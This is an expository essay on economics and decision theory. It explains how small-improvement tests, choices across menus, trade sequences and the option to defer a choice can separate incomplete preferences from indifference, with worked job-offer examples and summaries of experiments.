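# Telling incomplete preferences from indifference by letting people defer a choice

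## Indifference, incompleteness, and why a forced choice cannot separate them

In economics and decision theory, a person's preferences are a ranking of the options she might face. Textbook theory assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, she either likes one better or likes both equally. Someone who cannot settle between two job offers may still have complete preferences, because she may be indifferent, valuing the offers exactly equally. Or she may have no ranking of the two offers, in which case her preferences are incomplete. The two conditions look much alike from outside. Experimental economists have tried to tell them apart by letting people defer the choice, usually at a small cost. The idea is that an indifferent person has little reason to pay for a delay.

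Doubts about completeness are as old as modern utility theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern conceded that it might be more realistic to allow for people who can neither say which of two options they prefer nor say that the two are equally desirable. Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that completeness was perhaps the most questionable axiom of the theory, inaccurate as a description and hard to accept even as a norm. Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, quote both passages and add a medical example. One treatment should give a patient 20 more years at 70 per cent quality of life, and another 15 more years at 90 per cent. Multiplying years by quality gives 14 for the first and 13.5 for the second, but this calculation only helps a patient who already has a fixed rate at which she trades length of life for quality.

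### The definitions

Write x ≽ y for "she likes x at least as much as y". This is weak preference, and Danan (2006), in *Revealed preference and indifferent selection*, derives strict preference and indifference from it. Incompleteness comes out of the same relation:

- Strict preference, x ≻ y: x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not.
- Indifference, x ∼ y: x ≽ y and y ≽ x both hold.
- Incompleteness between x and y: neither holds. Such a pair is unranked.

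Preferences are complete if every pair of options is ranked. They are transitive if x ≽ y and y ≽ z together imply x ≽ z. Transitivity does not require completeness, so a person can be consistent across all the pairs she ranks and still leave others unranked.

On this definition, indifference is a positive judgment that two options are worth the same, and it commits her to ranking them alike against every other option. If x ∼ y and a third option z is better than y, then by transitivity z is also better than x. If she has not ranked x and y, z can be better than y without being better than x.

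### Three jobs

Suppose Nora has three job offers and scores each from 0 to 10 on pay and on free time. Job A gets (2, 7), job B (7, 2) and job C (8, 3). She has no idea how much free time a point of pay is worth, so she ranks one job at least as high as another only when it scores at least as high on both criteria. Tom gives the jobs the same scores but ranks them by total score.

| Pair | Nora (must win on both) | Tom (adds the scores) |
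|---|---|---|
| A (2, 7) and B (7, 2) | Unranked | Indifferent, 9 each |
| B (7, 2) and C (8, 3) | C above B | C above B, 11 to 9 |
| A (2, 7) and C (8, 3) | Unranked | C above A, 11 to 9 |

The scores come from an example in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2022), with two points added to each. For Nora, A is unranked against both B and C. If being unranked were transitive, B and C would be unranked too, but C beats B on both counts. Tom's indifference, by contrast, is transitive. If a fourth job D also totals 9, he is indifferent between B and A and between A and D. Then B ≽ A ≽ D and D ≽ A ≽ B, so B ∼ D by the transitivity of ≽.

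Job C is also job B with a point added to each score. For Tom the improvement breaks the tie with A at once. For Nora it changes nothing about A. (The small-improvement test, which adds a little money to one option, uses this contrast.)

Nora and Tom are looking at the same jobs, so whether A and B are tied or unranked must depend on each person's preferences rather than on the jobs. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) gives the example of a shopper choosing between a bundle of 3 apples and 4 oranges and a bundle of 1 apple and 7 oranges. The shopper may be indifferent between the bundles or unable to rank them. These two cases differ only in the shopper's preferences, since the fruit is the same in both. An experimenter therefore cannot tell indifference from incompleteness by choosing options that seem hard to compare.

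### Choices across menus

A menu is the set of options offered in one decision. A choice correspondence, written C(S), gives for each menu S the options in S that a person would be willing to choose. C(S) may contain more than one option.

The classical consistency condition on these sets is the weak axiom of revealed preference. Suppose someone is willing to choose x from a menu that also contains y. Then whenever she is willing to choose y from another menu containing both, she must also be willing to choose x. Tom satisfies this condition, since he would take either job from {A, B} and only C from {A, B, C}.

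Nora violates the axiom, at least if she follows the rule of undominated choice, under which she is willing to take any option that no other option on the menu beats. From {A, B} she would take either job. From {A, B, C} she would take A or C but not B, because C beats B. This violates the axiom because she is willing to choose B when A is available, yet rejects B from a larger menu where she is willing to choose A. She has made no mistake. When a person's choices over all menus from a finite set of options satisfy the axiom, we can always describe them as picking the best options under some complete and transitive ranking.

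Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, used this to argue against the common belief that preferences revealed by choice must be complete. They weakened the axiom so that x has to be choosable from a menu only if, for *every* option the person would choose from that menu, she would choose x from some menu that also contains that option. Nora's choices satisfy this weaker axiom because she never takes B when C is available. In principle, then, choices from several menus can reveal an unranked pair without giving the person an option to defer.

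### What a forced choice records

The input, C(S), lists everything a person would be willing to choose, but an experimenter sees only the one option the person picks.

Suppose Nora, Tom and Ida must each choose a job from {A, B}, and all three take A. Ida strictly prefers A, Tom is indifferent between the two jobs, and Nora cannot rank them. The experimenter records the same choice for all three, despite their different preferences.

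For this reason, Danan distinguishes a person's behavioural preference, which describes what she would select if she had to choose, from her cognitive preference, which describes which options she likes at least as much as which others. He links them by assuming only that she always selects an option she strictly prefers. His example is a shopper who always takes the bundle with the larger total quantity of two goods and breaks ties in favour of the first good. Her tastes may match her behaviour exactly, she may care only about the total, or she may be indifferent between all bundles and break every tie arbitrarily. All these tastes fit every choice she makes between two bundles. To narrow them down, Danan has to assume that her tastes vary continuously and that some nearby bundle is always better. He also assumes from the outset that her tastes are complete, and without that assumption a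 wider range of tastes would fit her behaviour.

The usual shortcut in economics is to assume that indifferent people visibly randomise, for instance by tossing a coin. Danan finds this hard to justify, and he seems right. Someone who values two options equally loses nothing by just taking one, so she has no reason to toss a coin.

Nishimura and Ok (2018) point out in *Preference Structures* that the ranking an observer infers from pairwise choices is complete by construction, because every pair yields a pick. They model a person as having both this observed ranking and an unobserved one, which covers only the comparisons she is sure about and may have gaps. Completeness in forced-choice data therefore comes from the design and is not a finding about the subjects. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in one part of their experiment in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, told subjects to choose whichever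 answer fitted best if they did not know how they ranked two gambles or ranked them the same. That instruction is sensible for a forced choice, but the same two answers then record strict preference, indifference and incompleteness. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) similarly objects that forced comparisons give a pick made under conflict or indifference the same authority as a decisive judgment.

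Asking the same question many times may still not separate indifference from incompleteness. Suppose the experimenter offers {A, B} twenty times and the subject takes A eleven times. Tom could produce that record by breaking his tie differently from day to day. Nora could produce it because she has no ranking of A and B to guide her. So could someone like Ida, if her preference for A is weak and her attention wanders. Ok and Tserenjigmid add that a person who knows which option she likes best may still experiment with another now and then.

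Their paper examines what further menus can reveal, and two of its cases can be put in terms of the jobs. Tom splits his choices evenly between A and B, and always takes C over either. Nora splits evenly between A and B and between A and C, but always takes C over B. No complete and transitive ranking allows Nora's record if she randomises only between options she ranks equally, since A would have to tie with both B and C while C beat B. The two records are the same on {A, B}, so only the choices involving C distinguish them.

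Even this fails when choices are noisy. If Nora occasionally takes B by mistake from {B, C} and from the full menu, every option has some chance of being chosen from every menu. Any such record passes Ok and Tserenjigmid's test for indifference, because the test checks only whether each probability is above zero. In their example, a person who takes x over y 99 times in 100 also passes as indifferent, though it is far more natural to think that she prefers x and occasionally errs. They acknowledge that their tests give necessary but not sufficient conditions.

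Nora's clean record also has another possible explanation. Someone might have an ordinary utility for each job, 4 for B, 5 for A and 6 for C, but be unable to notice a difference smaller than 1.5. She could not tell A from B or A from C, but she would see that C is better than B, so her choices would match Nora's exactly. Ok and Tserenjigmid treat this kind of imperfect discrimination as one form that incomplete preferences can take. A psychologist might instead say that her preferences are complete but her perception is coarse, and we cannot tell from choice frequencies which description is right.

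*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) notes that researchers can rarely observe one person choosing many times from every pair, so they pool subjects. A 50–50 split between A and B in the pooled data might then come from a population in which everyone has a firm preference, half for A and half for B.

Forced choices do carry some evidence of indifference and incompleteness. Nielsen and Rigotti asked the same people to make the same comparisons with and without the extra answers "exactly the same" and "I don't know". Violations of transitivity were far more common when people had to choose, and indifference and incompleteness together could account for about a third of the violations under forced choice. This is a good reason to suspect forced answers in general, but it does not identify which answers came from unranked pairs, and it leaves most of the violations unexplained.

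### Tentative and assertive incompleteness

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen distinguished tentative from assertive incompleteness. Incompleteness is tentative if the person has not ranked the options yet but would do so with more thought or information. It is assertive if she holds that the options cannot be ranked, so further thought would not lead her to rank them.

Nora's case could be either. Perhaps she has never worked with so little free time, and a month in job B would teach her how much she values a free evening. Or perhaps she has thought it through and believes she has no exchange rate between pay and free time. Her scores and whatever she picks when forced to choose are the same in both cases.

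Nielsen and Rigotti give the example of a person who cannot choose between two insurance policies. If she is unsure how likely she is to fall ill, better statistics may settle her choice. They will not help if she is unsure how much risk she can live with, but more reflection might, so uncertainty about one's own tastes is not automatically assertive. The distinction matters for deferral because only someone whose incompleteness is tentative, rather than assertive, can hope to gain something by waiting.

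### What it does to welfare measurement

Danan gives a small case in which misreading a pick does harm. A planner must choose between policies a and a′ for two people. The first strictly prefers a. The second is indifferent but, when asked, happens to pick a′. Policy a is better for the first person and no worse for the second, yet a planner who reads the pick as a preference sees a conflict and may leave a′ in place. If the second person instead picks a′ because she cannot rank the policies, the planner can't assume that a is at least as good for her, and the case for a needs further argument.

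The same gap appears when economists measure how well off someone is. If a person's preferences are complete, there is one sure sum that she finds exactly as good as a given gamble. Karni and Vierø show that if her preferences are incomplete, there is a range of sums that she ranks neither above nor below the gamble. They use the width of that range to measure how incomplete her preferences are. For example, one person might find a coin toss for €100 exactly as good as €42, while another might be unable to rank it against any sum between €35 and €48.

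Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, apply this to whole lives. Their measure is equivalent income: the income which, combined with perfect health and social relations, a person would find as good as her actual situation. Complete preferences give one figure and incomplete preferences give an interval. To rank people one has to turn each interval into a number, and under four axioms that the paper sets out the number must take the form

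well-being = (1 − α) × lower bound + α × upper bound,

with a weight α between 0 and 1 that the axioms do not fix. Say Lotte's interval runs from €1,200 to €2,600 a month and Pieter has a single value of €1,500. At α = 0 Lotte is the worse off. At any α above about 0.21 Pieter is. Nothing in either person's preferences says which α to use, so whoever compares them has to make a value judgment.

Burone and Decancq surveyed 2,050 Dutch adults and offered "Don't know" as an answer, and 26 per cent said at least once that they could not rank their own situation against an alternative. Only 42 per cent of the people in the bottom tenth by the lower bounds of equivalent income were still there by the upper bounds, and measured inequality changed by up to five points on the Gini scale. Two thirds of the people in the bottom tenth by lower bounds had answered "Don't know", and they had higher incomes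 than that position would suggest. Burone and Decancq take no position on whether these answers came from unfamiliar trade-offs, unfinished thinking or options that truly cannot be compared, so their figures mix tentative with assertive incompleteness. If the survey had forced an answer each time, it would have produced a single equivalent income for each person who answered "Don't know", at an arbitrary point inside the interval, and readers could not have identified these people from the results.

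## Testing with small improvements

The oldest way to tell indifference from an incomplete preference is to make one option slightly better and see whether the person then chooses it. The statistician Leonard Savage suggested this test in 1954, and Danan later formalised it. If someone is indifferent between x and y, adding any bonus to one of them, however small, should make her choose that option. If she strictly prefers x, she should still choose it when the bonus on y is small enough. Savage and Danan used the test to tell indifference from strict preference, not to find unranked pairs. Philosophers, including Ronald de Sousa, Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang, used the same idea in what they call the small-improvement argument, which is about options that a person cannot rank as better, worse or equal.

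### The steps

1. Find options x and y such that the subject strictly prefers neither.
2. Improve x slightly to get x+.
3. Confirm that she strictly prefers x+ to x.
4. Offer her x+ against y.

Raz's example is a choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Let x be the legal career and x+ the same career with €500 more a year.

Suppose she is indifferent, so that x ∼ y. By step 3, x+ ≻ x, and since x ≽ y, transitivity gives x+ ≽ y. If y ≽ x+ also held, then x ≽ y ≽ x+ would give x ≽ x+, which contradicts step 3. So x+ ≻ y, and she must choose the better-paid legal career over the clarinet. If she does not strictly prefer it, she was not indifferent between x and y. Step 1 has already excluded a strict preference between them, so x and y are unranked.

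If x and y are unranked from the start, nothing of this kind follows, and she may take either option in step 4.

The test is therefore one-sided. An indifferent person must take x+, so taking y counts against indifference. Taking x+ doesn't establish indifference, because a person with an unranked pair may take it too. Step 1 is also difficult in a forced choice. If she picks x over y and then keeps x when offered y+, she may simply prefer x.

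Improving each option in turn solves this second problem. Suppose she takes y from {x+, y} and x from {x, y+}. If she never takes a worse option, no complete and transitive ranking allows both picks, because it would require y ≽ x+ ≻ x ≽ y+ ≻ y, which makes y better than itself. Someone who tosses a coin whenever the options are unranked makes both picks only one time in four, so an experimenter needs to test several pairs per subject. With ten unranked pairs, the chance that she never makes both picks for any pair is about 6 per cent (0.75 to the tenth power).

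### Interchangeable in every menu

Eliaz and Ok generalised the idea beyond improvements. A person is indifferent between two options if she treats them as interchangeable in every menu. The options are unranked if she is willing to choose either one from the pair but treats them differently when some third option is available.

Ribeiro (2016), in *Preordens regulares e indiferença comportamental*, gives the interchangeability condition an exact form. Take any menu S and add either x or y to it. Then x and y are behaviourally indifferent if two things hold for every S:

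- she would choose x from S with x added exactly when she would choose y from S with y added;
- apart from x and y themselves, she would choose the same options in both cases.

Nora again has jobs A (2, 7), B (7, 2) and C (8, 3), plus two new ones, E, which scores (7, 2) like B, and F, which scores (1, 6). She would take either job from {A, B}, {A, E} and {B, E}, so her choices from these three menus don't show which pairs she is indifferent between and which she can't compare. Her choices from the menus with C and F do show this.

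| Other job on the menu | Paired with A | Paired with B | Paired with E |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (8, 3) | A or C | C | C |
| F (1, 6) | A | B or F | E or F |

B and E compare the same way with the other options, so she is indifferent between them. A and B compare differently, so they are unranked. The small-improvement test applies this criterion with a third option made for the purpose, such as C, a slightly better B, or F, a slightly worse A. An experimenter who uses only ready-made options has to hope that one of them happens to reveal the same difference.

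Ribeiro's thesis, whose argument also appeared in the journal article *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016), explains what happens when no such option exists. Eliaz and Ok work with rankings they call regular, in which every unranked pair has a third option that is strictly ranked against one member and unranked against the other. This requirement doesn't restrict how people may choose. Ribeiro proves that any transitive ranking with gaps has exactly one regular extension with the same strict preferences, and that both rankings fit the same choices. The extension only relabels some unranked pairs as indifferent. If A and B were the only jobs in the world, Nora's willingness to take either would count as indifference, whatever she felt about them. So the criterion detects incompleteness only when the incompleteness affects some other choice.

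It also requires a lot of data, since it refers to every menu. An experimenter can select the most informative menus, but someone working with purchase records cannot. In *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, Ribeiro and Cajueiro (2025) show that checking such records against an incomplete ranking is computationally hard. Gerasimou (2021) applies computational methods to laboratory choices for a similar purpose in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*.

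### Sequences of trades

Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, separates indifference from incompleteness by what happens when someone swaps options repeatedly. If the options are unranked, she can end up with something worse than she started with, which never happens if she is indifferent between the options she swaps.

Suppose Nora holds job C. She cannot rank it against A, so she accepts a swap to A. She cannot rank A against B either, so she accepts a swap to B. B is worse than C on both pay and free time, although in each swap she did not rank the new job below the one she gave up. Tom refuses the first swap because C totals 11 and A totals 9. He is willing to swap between A and B repeatedly, and he can do so without losing anything.

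Mandler also claims that one-shot choices cannot distinguish indifference from incompleteness. This is consistent with Eliaz and Ok, because they combine what a person would choose from several menus.

The trade test is also one-sided. If Nora makes both swaps, that is evidence that her preferences are incomplete or that she made a mistake. Refusing the second swap shows little, because her preferences may still be incomplete and she may refuse only because she remembers recently holding C and has decided never to end up with anything worse.

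*The Myth of the Indifference Curve*, a later book chapter (Mandler, 2025), defines two options as indifferent when exactly the same things are better than each and exactly the same things are worse. By that definition, people are almost never indifferent, and most pairs they cannot strictly rank are unranked rather than tied. The conclusion is plausible for unlike options such as careers, where an exact tie would be a coincidence. But it assumes that tiny differences affect a person's preferences at all.

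### Choices that vary from one occasion to the next

Ok and Tserenjigmid extend the criterion to people who may choose differently when they face the same menu again. A person strictly prefers x to y if she takes x every time. If she sometimes takes each, she is either indifferent between them or does not rank them, and her choices against third options show which. Indifference requires that she always takes x over a third option z exactly when she always takes y over z, and never takes x over z exactly when she never takes y over z. So if she is indifferent and always takes the small improvement x+ over x, she also always takes x+ over y. If she always takes x+ over x but only sometimes takes it over y, x and y are unranked.

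They prove which records of choice fit each case. Both cases require that if she sometimes takes an option from a large menu, she also sometimes takes it from any smaller menu that contains it. The other requirement differs by one word. Consider an option and the set of things she sometimes takes from a menu:

- If indifference explains all the variation, it is enough that she sometimes takes the option over *some* member of that set in a pairwise choice. She must then sometimes take it from the menu too.
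- If incompleteness is allowed, this follows only when she sometimes takes the option over *every* member of the set.

Nora fails the first requirement but meets the second, just as she violated the weak axiom of revealed preference but satisfied Eliaz and Ok's weaker version.

Passing the weaker test does not show that a person lacks a ranking. Ok and Tserenjigmid prove that choices always pass it under the standard random-utility model, in which a person has an ordinary utility for each option plus a random error at each decision. It is also hard to establish "always" from a finite number of trials. Someone who takes x+ over y 90 per cent of the time has about a 12 per cent chance of doing so in all of twenty trials.

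### What the argument assumes

The derivation above used transitivity. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024) work out exactly how much transitivity the argument needs and show that a small improvement is one of three changes that would work.

| Change to x | What the subject's preferences show | What must hold for x and y to be unranked |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better, x+ | She does not strictly prefer x+ to y | If a ≻ b and b ∼ c, then a ≻ c |
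| Slightly worse, x− | She does not strictly prefer y to x− | If a ∼ b and b ≻ c, then a ≻ c |
| Different but equally good, x̂ | She strictly prefers x̂ to y, or y to x̂ | If a ∼ b and b ∼ c, then a ∼ c |

In every row, she starts with no strict preference between x and y. Each condition is both necessary and sufficient, and it has to hold only among the three options in the test. To illustrate an equally good change, they describe a music lover who has no strict preference between an opera recording and a Bob Dylan concert. She is indifferent between that concert and the one he gave the next night, but she strictly prefers the second concert to the opera recording because it had one extra song.

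The weaker conclusion that *some* pair among the three is unranked follows from a weaker assumption, Suzumura consistency. This says that if a chain of "at least as good as" leads from a first option to a second, she does not strictly prefer the second to the first. Suppose again that x ∼ y. If y were at least as good as x+, the chain x ≽ y ≽ x+ would violate consistency, because she strictly prefers x+ to x. She does not strictly prefer x+ to y either, so x+ and y are unranked even though x and y are not.

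Without such a condition the argument fails, because every result of this kind is also compatible with a complete ranking in which x+ ≻ x, x ∼ y and x+ ∼ y. This ranking is intransitive, but it contains no cycle of strict preferences.

*The argument from small improvement is a red herring* (2023) argues that the small-improvement argument supports incompleteness only if we have an independent reason to favour transitivity over completeness. Someone who was already sure of completeness could use the same choices to conclude that preferences are intransitive.

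There are such reasons, but they are not decisive. A person with the intransitive ranking likes y at least as much as x+, and x at least as much as y, so she can trade x+ for y, trade y for x, and then pay to get x+ back. Van Hees and colleagues note that Suzumura consistency rules out such cycles. This protects someone who swaps only when she likes the new option at least as much as the old one, but Nora also accepts swaps between jobs she does not rank against each other, and she went from C to B. Nielsen and Rigotti's finding that forced choices produce more intransitivity is another such reason, but it does not show that completeness is what fails whenever a small improvement does not settle a choice.

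### When people cannot notice the improvement

The intransitive ranking can also come from indifference that persists after small changes, which economists call "thick" indifference. In 1956 the psychologist Duncan Luce described a long row of cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one gram more than the cup before it. A drinker would be indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, but not between the first and the last. Luce modelled this with a semiorder, in which a person strictly prefers one option only if its utility exceeds the other's by more than a threshold δ.

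A semiorder can produce a false positive in the small-improvement test even after the subject has passed step 3. Suppose she can't notice differences in value smaller than €10, and the options are worth €100 (x), €108 (y) and €115 (x+) to her. She notices that x+ is better than x, but not the €8 difference between x and y or the €7 difference between y and x+. She therefore chooses like someone with an unranked pair, even though she values every option at an exact sum.

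A larger improvement removes the problem. If she notices no difference between x and y, then y is worth at most δ more than x. An improvement of more than 2δ therefore makes x+ better than y by more than δ, so she must choose x+. In the example, any bonus above €20 is large enough.

The threshold δ may differ between comparisons. Most people can see that a job paying €5 more is better than an otherwise identical one, but they may be unable to notice a difference worth hundreds of euros between a legal career and a musical one. The bound of 2δ has to use a person's threshold for unlike options, but step 3 measures her threshold for near-identical ones.

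Duffy and Smith (2024), in *The random thickness of indifference*, studied coarse perception where the experimenter knows which option is better. Their 113 subjects chose between two lines on a screen and earned more for picking the longer one. The longer line was always 240 pixels, the other was 1 to 30 pixels shorter, and subjects knew that one was always longer. They could see only one line at a time but could switch between them as often as they liked. Each subject saw twelve pairs, ten times each. In five of the ten trials for each pair, subjects had to pick a line. In the other five they could also express indifference, and the computer then chose by coin toss. One trial of each kind counted for payment. The longer line paid $10, and the shorter one paid about 33 cents less for each pixel of difference.

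| Difference | Cost of picking the shorter line | Correct when forced | Correct with coin allowed | Chose the coin | Wrong with coin allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | $0.33 | 49.7% | 45.8% | 18.6% | 35.6% |
| 5 pixels | $1.67 | 69.2% | 60.2% | 14.9% | 25.0% |
| 15 pixels | $5.00 | 91.0% | 85.0% | 9.0% | 6.0% |
| 30 pixels | $10.00 | 98.6% | 96.8% | 2.1% | 1.1% |

When the lines differed by one pixel, subjects in the forced trials did no better than chance. If the extra pixel is treated as a small improvement, it did not determine their choices, even though the lines differ only in length and so present no conflict between criteria.

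The answers were also unstable. In 518 cases a subject chose the coin at least once in her five trials with a given pair, but she chose it all five times in only three of those cases. Only one subject chose it all five times with the one-pixel pair. A fixed threshold would have produced the same answer each time, so indifference here was random as well as thick. A larger bonus therefore makes subjects more likely to choose the better option, but no bonus guarantees that choice, whereas 2δ does in Luce's model.

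Choosing the coin did not always mean that a subject saw no difference. More risk-averse subjects chose it more often, as did those who thought the toss favoured the longer line for other people. Duffy and Smith note that their figures may understate indifference, since subjects could randomise by varying their own picks, or overstate it, since some may have preferred the coin's known odds to the unknown odds of judging the lines correctly by eye. Researchers interpret even tasks this simple in different ways. Duffy and Smith describe an experiment by Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill in which subjects could bet on which of two rectangles was larger or randomise between the bets. Most behaved as their stated beliefs implied, and the experimenters argued that incomplete preferences best explained the behaviour of the rest.

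### A ladder of improvements

A subject may not notice a single small bonus, so an experimenter can increase the bonus step by step until the subject always takes the improved option, then do the same for the other option. The table shows what five people would do with jobs A (2, 7) and B (7, 2) if the bonus came in whole points of pay and could raise a score above 10.

| Person | Bonus on A that settles the choice | Bonus on B that settles the choice |
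|---|---|---|
| Tom, who adds the scores | 1 | 1 |
| Someone who adds but misses gaps of up to 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Someone who adds, then gives B 3 points for its location | 4 | None needed |
| Nora, who needs a job to be at least as good on both | 5 | No bonus is enough |
| Mia, who values a point of free time at between 0.5 and 2 points of pay | 3 | 6 |

Mia prefers one job to another only if it is better at every exchange rate in her range. With 3 points of pay added, A offers 2 points less pay than B but 5 points more free time, which is worth 2.5 points of pay even at a rate of 0.5. B needs 6 extra points of pay because at a rate of 2, A's extra free time is worth 10 points of pay, and B starts with only 5 points more pay than A.

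The ladder reveals when someone strictly prefers one option, because only the other then needs a bonus. It also measures the size of the gap, so an experimenter can disregard gaps no wider than ordinary errors of perception. The kind of bonus matters too. In Nora's row, more pay will never make her choose B over A, but 5 more points of free time would.

The test cannot distinguish Mia from someone with a complete ranking but poor discrimination. Someone who adds the scores, likes A 1.5 points better for its location, and misses any gap of up to 4 points would also need a bonus of 3 on A and 6 on B. If he missed such gaps in every comparison, step 3 would catch him, because he would fail to notice 3 extra points of pay on the same job. If he misses them only when comparing unlike jobs, he passes step 3 and gives the same answers as Mia on every rung. Ok and Tserenjigmid would count his preferences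 as incomplete too, and it is not obvious how having no exact exchange rate differs from being unable to find one. He and Mia might still differ in what they would give up to postpone the decision. In deferral experiments, what people give up to postpone is the small improvement.

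## What a decision to defer can reveal

The tests so far make the subject pick something every time, so a missing ranking shows up only as a pattern across several picks. If she may also decline to pick, one decision might be enough to reveal it. How much we can infer from that decision depends on who declines and why. Some theorists ask when a person would take nothing from a menu, and others ask what she would give up to keep a menu open until later.

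### Dominant choice

Two people look at the same insurance policies. One already has a policy and keeps it. The other has none and buys none, which may leave her worse off than any policy on offer would. Gerasimou (2016), in *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral*, counts only the uninsured shopper as deferring, because the person who keeps a policy has chosen a specific option. He also repeats a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to a bookshop and found two attractive encyclopedias. Schelling would have gladly bought either if it had been the only one there, but he couldn't decide between them and left with neither.

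Gerasimou models such people with a choice correspondence that may be empty:

C(A) = {x in A : x ≽ y for every y in A}.

Under the rule of dominant choice, a person picks an option only if it is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and otherwise defers. She never defers if her preferences are complete and transitive, because some option always qualifies. If her preferences are incomplete, she defers when the menu consists of an unranked pair, because neither option qualifies.

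Suppose Nora doesn't rank a and b against each other but prefers both to c. For example, a and b could be her jobs A and B, and c could be a job that scores 1 on both pay and free time. The table compares Nora, under each of two rules, with someone who is indifferent between a and b and also prefers both to c.

| Menu | a and b unranked, dominant choice | a and b unranked, undominated choice | Indifferent between a and b |
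|---|---|---|---|
| {a}, {b} or {c} | Takes the only option | Takes the only option | Takes the only option |
| {a, c} | a | a | a |
| {b, c} | b | b | b |
| {a, b} | Defers | a or b | a or b |
| {a, b, c} | Defers | a or b | a or b |

The last two columns are identical because c is worse than both a and b, so it cannot serve as the third option that Eliaz and Ok's test requires. Under dominant choice, the menu {a, b} is enough to tell incomplete preferences from indifference.

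If someone defers because she cannot compare a and b, improving a slightly does not end the deferral unless it makes a at least as good as b. Adding an option better than both does end it, because she takes that option at once. Gerasimou points out that someone who defers only because a menu is too large would not respond this way.

If a person's choices fit the model, they reveal how she ranks any two options x and y:

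- She prefers x to y if there is a menu containing both from which she would choose x but not y.
- She is indifferent if she would choose both or neither from every menu containing both, and would choose both from at least one.
- The pair is unranked if she would never choose either one when the other is available.

Without the words "at least one", an unranked pair would also count as a case of indifference. Unlike Eliaz and Ok's criterion, Gerasimou's requires neither a violation of the weak axiom of revealed preference nor a regular ranking. Under dominant choice, Nora defers when offered {A, B}, {A, C} or {A, B, C} and takes C from {B, C}. These choices are consistent with the axiom. She also avoids Mandler's losing sequence of trades, because she would not swap C for a job she cannot rank against it.

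A deferral shows that C(A) is empty and so reveals the whole set, but a pick still reveals only one member. Deferral can therefore distinguish incompleteness from indifference and strict preference, but telling those two apart still requires a small bonus.

The model is also easy to refute. Gerasimou proves that a person's choices fit it exactly when they meet four conditions:

1. She takes any option that is alone on the menu. This rules out deferral caused by bad options.
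2. Her active choices satisfy the weak axiom.
3. If she would choose an option from a menu, she would also choose it from any smaller menu that contains it.
4. If she would choose x from a menu that contains y, and y from another menu, she would choose x from the two menus combined.

Someone who defers from {a, b} but takes a from {a, b, c} violates the third condition. If her choices meet all four conditions, only one transitive ranking fits them. In Gerasimou's later laboratory study, models of incomplete preferences best explained the choices of 22 per cent of subjects. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues also conclude that experiments with free choice can help separate hesitant from irrational behaviour.

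Schelling went home with nothing when he would gladly have had either encyclopedia, so it may seem odd to call his behaviour rational. If we treat "take nothing" as an option d, he chooses a from {a, d} but d from {a, b, d}, which violates the weak axiom. Gerasimou replies that the axiom should apply only to active choices, though he grants that whether the overall behaviour is rational is partly a philosophical question. He also cites the consumer researcher Mary Frances Luce, who found that people sometimes defer because they expect to regret a wrong choice and blame themselves for it.

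Deferral is less puzzling when the person gets another chance to choose. In an earlier version of the paper, Gerasimou (2015) adds a second period in which she must pick from every menu, as someone with job offers eventually must. By then she has a complete ranking that keeps her earlier comparisons and fills the gaps. She might defer from {a, b} today and next week choose a, but she would choose either over c both times. The model does not describe how she fills the gaps, but it allows for her learning more about the options in the meantime.

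### Paying to keep both options open

In the summary of his dissertation, *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, Danan (2005) proposes an assumption called "reflecting-then-acting": a person is undecided between x and y if and only if she strictly prefers postponing the choice to committing now to either one. She is therefore comparing menus, where {x} means committing to x today and {x, y} means choosing between x and y later.

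A decision to postpone does not by itself show a strict preference for postponing. An indifferent person loses nothing by waiting, so she might do it for no particular reason. Danan therefore adds a small gain to committing now. Let x+ be x with this gain, which she loses if she waits. If she is indifferent between x and y, the argument runs as follows:

1. If she keeps {x, y} open, she ends up with x or y.
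2. Her tastes will not have changed by then and she will have learned nothing new, so either option will be worth exactly what x is worth to her today.
3. She neither enjoys nor dislikes the wait itself, so {x, y} ∼ {x}.
4. She prefers x+ to x, so {x+} ≻ {x}. By transitivity, {x+} ≻ {x, y}.

She should therefore commit to x+. If she gives it up to keep {x, y} open, she was not indifferent.

The argument also covers strict preference if both options carry the bonus. If she prefers x to y, she would choose x later, so taking x+ now is better than waiting. But if the experimenter offered a bonus only on y, she might sensibly refuse y+ and wait to get x. The experimenter should therefore let her take x+ now, take y+ now, or choose between x and y later.

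Suppose someone values a concert ticket and a restaurant voucher at €40 each, and the bonus is 50 cents. Committing is worth €40.50 and waiting €40. If she values the ticket at €45 instead, committing to it is worth €45.50 and waiting €45. Waiting costs her 50 cents in both cases, as it would under any complete ranking of the two.

This conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- **No new information.** Suppose she expects to learn tomorrow whether the ticket is worth €38 or €42 to her, with equal chances, while the voucher is worth €40 for certain. Waiting is then worth €41 on average, because she takes the ticket if it is worth €42 and the voucher otherwise. She has complete preferences today, yet she should give up the bonus. (This is taste uncertainty.)
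- **Stable tastes.** She must also expect her tastes to stay the same. If she thinks her mood will favour one option tomorrow, she has the same reason to wait as someone who expects to learn something.
- **No pleasure in waiting.** She must care only about what she ends up with. If putting off the decision is a relief worth more than 50 cents to her, she will defer even if she is indifferent.
- **A bonus that matters.** She must notice the 50 cents, want it, and understand that she can't get it later.
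- **Transitivity**, which the last step uses.

If all of these conditions hold, nobody with complete preferences will pay to postpone a choice. In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let subjects postpone choosing at a small cost and concluded that preferences are significantly incomplete.

### Whether undecided people want to postpone

Danan assumes that someone who pays to postpone is undecided, and that everyone who is undecided would rather postpone. The derivation supports only the first claim, so the second needs a separate defence.

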